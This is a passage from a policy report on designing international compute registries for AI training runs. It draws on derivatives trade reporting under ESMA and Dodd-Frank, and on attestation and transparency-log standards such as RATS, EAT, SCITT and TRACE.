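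Correcting the errors takes longer. In one campaign, ESMA asked 18 national authorities to contact 86 reporting companies about 228 problems. A year later, the number of misreported contracts had fallen by at least half in 65% of the cases. When the two reports came from different countries, ESMA could not tell in advance which one was wrong, so both countries' authorities might have to investigate. A compute registry that finds such a mismatch should give both regulators a deadline to investigate, or each may wait for the other.

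### Whether two reports are worth the cost

The EU now wants to move away from two-sided reporting. ESMA's *Final Report On the Call for Evidence* (2026) lists it as one of three main causes of high reporting costs, along with uncoordinated rule changes and overlapping reporting duties. ESMA found that comparing and correcting the two reports is costly and adds too little for supervisors when both contain much the same information. It judged that the most feasible interim option was to extend arrangements in which one party reports for both.

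ESMA recommends a "report once" system that would combine three sets of EU reporting rules. It estimates that companies spend between €1 billion and €4.2 billion a year on the current systems and would save 22% to 24% of that. The cost range is wide because ESMA extrapolated from a small survey, and the savings come from the whole reform, not only from dropping the second report. The new system could be in place by the second half of 2031, according to Linklaters' *ESMA’s final report proposes annual net cost savings*. A-Team Insight's *Report Once* notes that ESMA also proposes easing the requirements for delegated reporting and for comparing reports before then.

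This is a serious warning for anyone planning double registration of training runs, but the case for a second report is stronger for training runs than for derivatives. Both parties to a derivative know its terms, and most have little reason to lie about them. A developer close to a threshold does have a reason to lie, and its cloud provider's billing records offer separate evidence. The second report should be short, because each extra field would create more mismatches to investigate. The run number, cluster, dates and chip-hours would be enough.

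### The promise that regulators could not sign

US law was also an obstacle. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, other regulators generally had to sign an agreement before they could get data from an American repository. They had to promise to keep the data confidential and to indemnify the repository and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, against the expenses of any lawsuit that resulted from sharing it.

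In 2012 an official of the US Securities and Exchange Commission told Congress that most foreign governments lacked the legal authority to make such a promise, according to Treasury & Risk's *SEC Wants Change in Dodd-Frank* (2012). The CFTC made exceptions, for example when a foreign regulator also recognised the repository and its own rules had required companies to report the data there. That exception did not help a regulator that wanted to see contracts reported only under American rules.

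Congress repealed the requirement in December 2015. The CFTC's *Amendments to the Swap Data Access Provisions of Part 49* (2018) notes that no regulator, foreign or domestic, had ever signed one of the agreements. The new access rules took effect in August 2018, eight years after Dodd-Frank. Foreign regulators must still promise confidentiality and may see only data relevant to their own responsibilities. Once a repository has the signed promise, it has up to 180 days to provide access.

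A compute registry can avoid this problem by asking foreign regulators for confidentiality and leaving liability with the operator. The operator can buy insurance, as Aviareto does for the aircraft registry. Before writing the terms into a treaty, the negotiators should also ask each government's lawyers whether their government could sign the access agreement.

Agreeing on codes is also much cheaper before reporting starts. ESMA found that major reporting companies spend about as much on adapting to rule changes as on running their reporting systems. BIS is still accepting comments on its monthly shipment reports, so anyone who wants to link them to other registries later could ask it now to require LEIs for companies and serial numbers for chips.

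### Standards for evidence that crosses borders

Registries also need a common way to exchange technical evidence. If one verifier confirms the identity of a chip in Malaysia, a regulator in Singapore should be able to use the result without building its own connection to the chip. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, has published two that could help.

RATS, short for Remote Attestation Procedures, defines the roles in checking a device. The device, or attester, produces signed evidence about itself. A verifier checks this evidence against known details of genuine devices and issues a result. The relying party then decides how to act on that result. The Entity Attestation Token, or EAT, is a common format for the signed claims. For a registry, these might include the chip's identifier, its software version and, as in the location checks, a fresh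 random number.

RATS leaves each relying party to decide which verifiers it trusts. Singapore might accept a result from Nvidia, but China probably wouldn't. A common format would let a neutral verifier serve several registries with the same software, but it wouldn't remove such disagreements.

A transparency log is a list whose operator can add entries but can't secretly remove them. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an IETF project, describes how to keep such logs for signed statements. A typical log combines the fingerprints of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one fingerprint is left. Changing any old entry would change this final fingerprint. To prove that one entry is in a log of 20 million, the operator needs to supply only about 25 other fingerprints, or 800 bytes.

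Two rival registries could each send the other its final fingerprint every day. As with a commitment, if one later opened a record, the other could check that nobody had altered it since the day the fingerprint was sent. An operator could still show different versions of its log to different readers, so readers have to compare the fingerprints they receive.

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) combines RATS, EAT, SCITT and other standards in one signed record. OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took it up in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), a TRACE record covers the computing environment, the software that ran, the policies that applied, the sensitivity of the data and the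 tools an AI agent used. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself.)

OPAQUE built TRACE for AI agents and other confidential workloads, not for compute registries. The listed contents of a TRACE record don't include a chip's owner, the chip-hours used or a training run's total FLOP. A registry could probably add a run number and chip-hours to a similar record, which would help when a developer rents compute from several providers. But a secret training run would have no record, so TRACE could not replace compute accounting.

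The chief executive of OPAQUE, the vendor of TRACE, says the product makes it possible to prove what AI systems "actually did". This is true only if the hardware is secure and the record covers everything the system did. OPAQUE also reports about 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package many times, and the figure doesn't show that any regulator relies on the software.

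The arrangements for running TRACE were still changing when OPAQUE announced it. The company's press release said that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, would host the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine reported this, then corrected its article after learning that OPAQUE and the Linux Foundation had removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements. A registry designer could reasonably adopt the RATS roles and the EAT format now, and wait to see who maintains TRACE before requiring its use.
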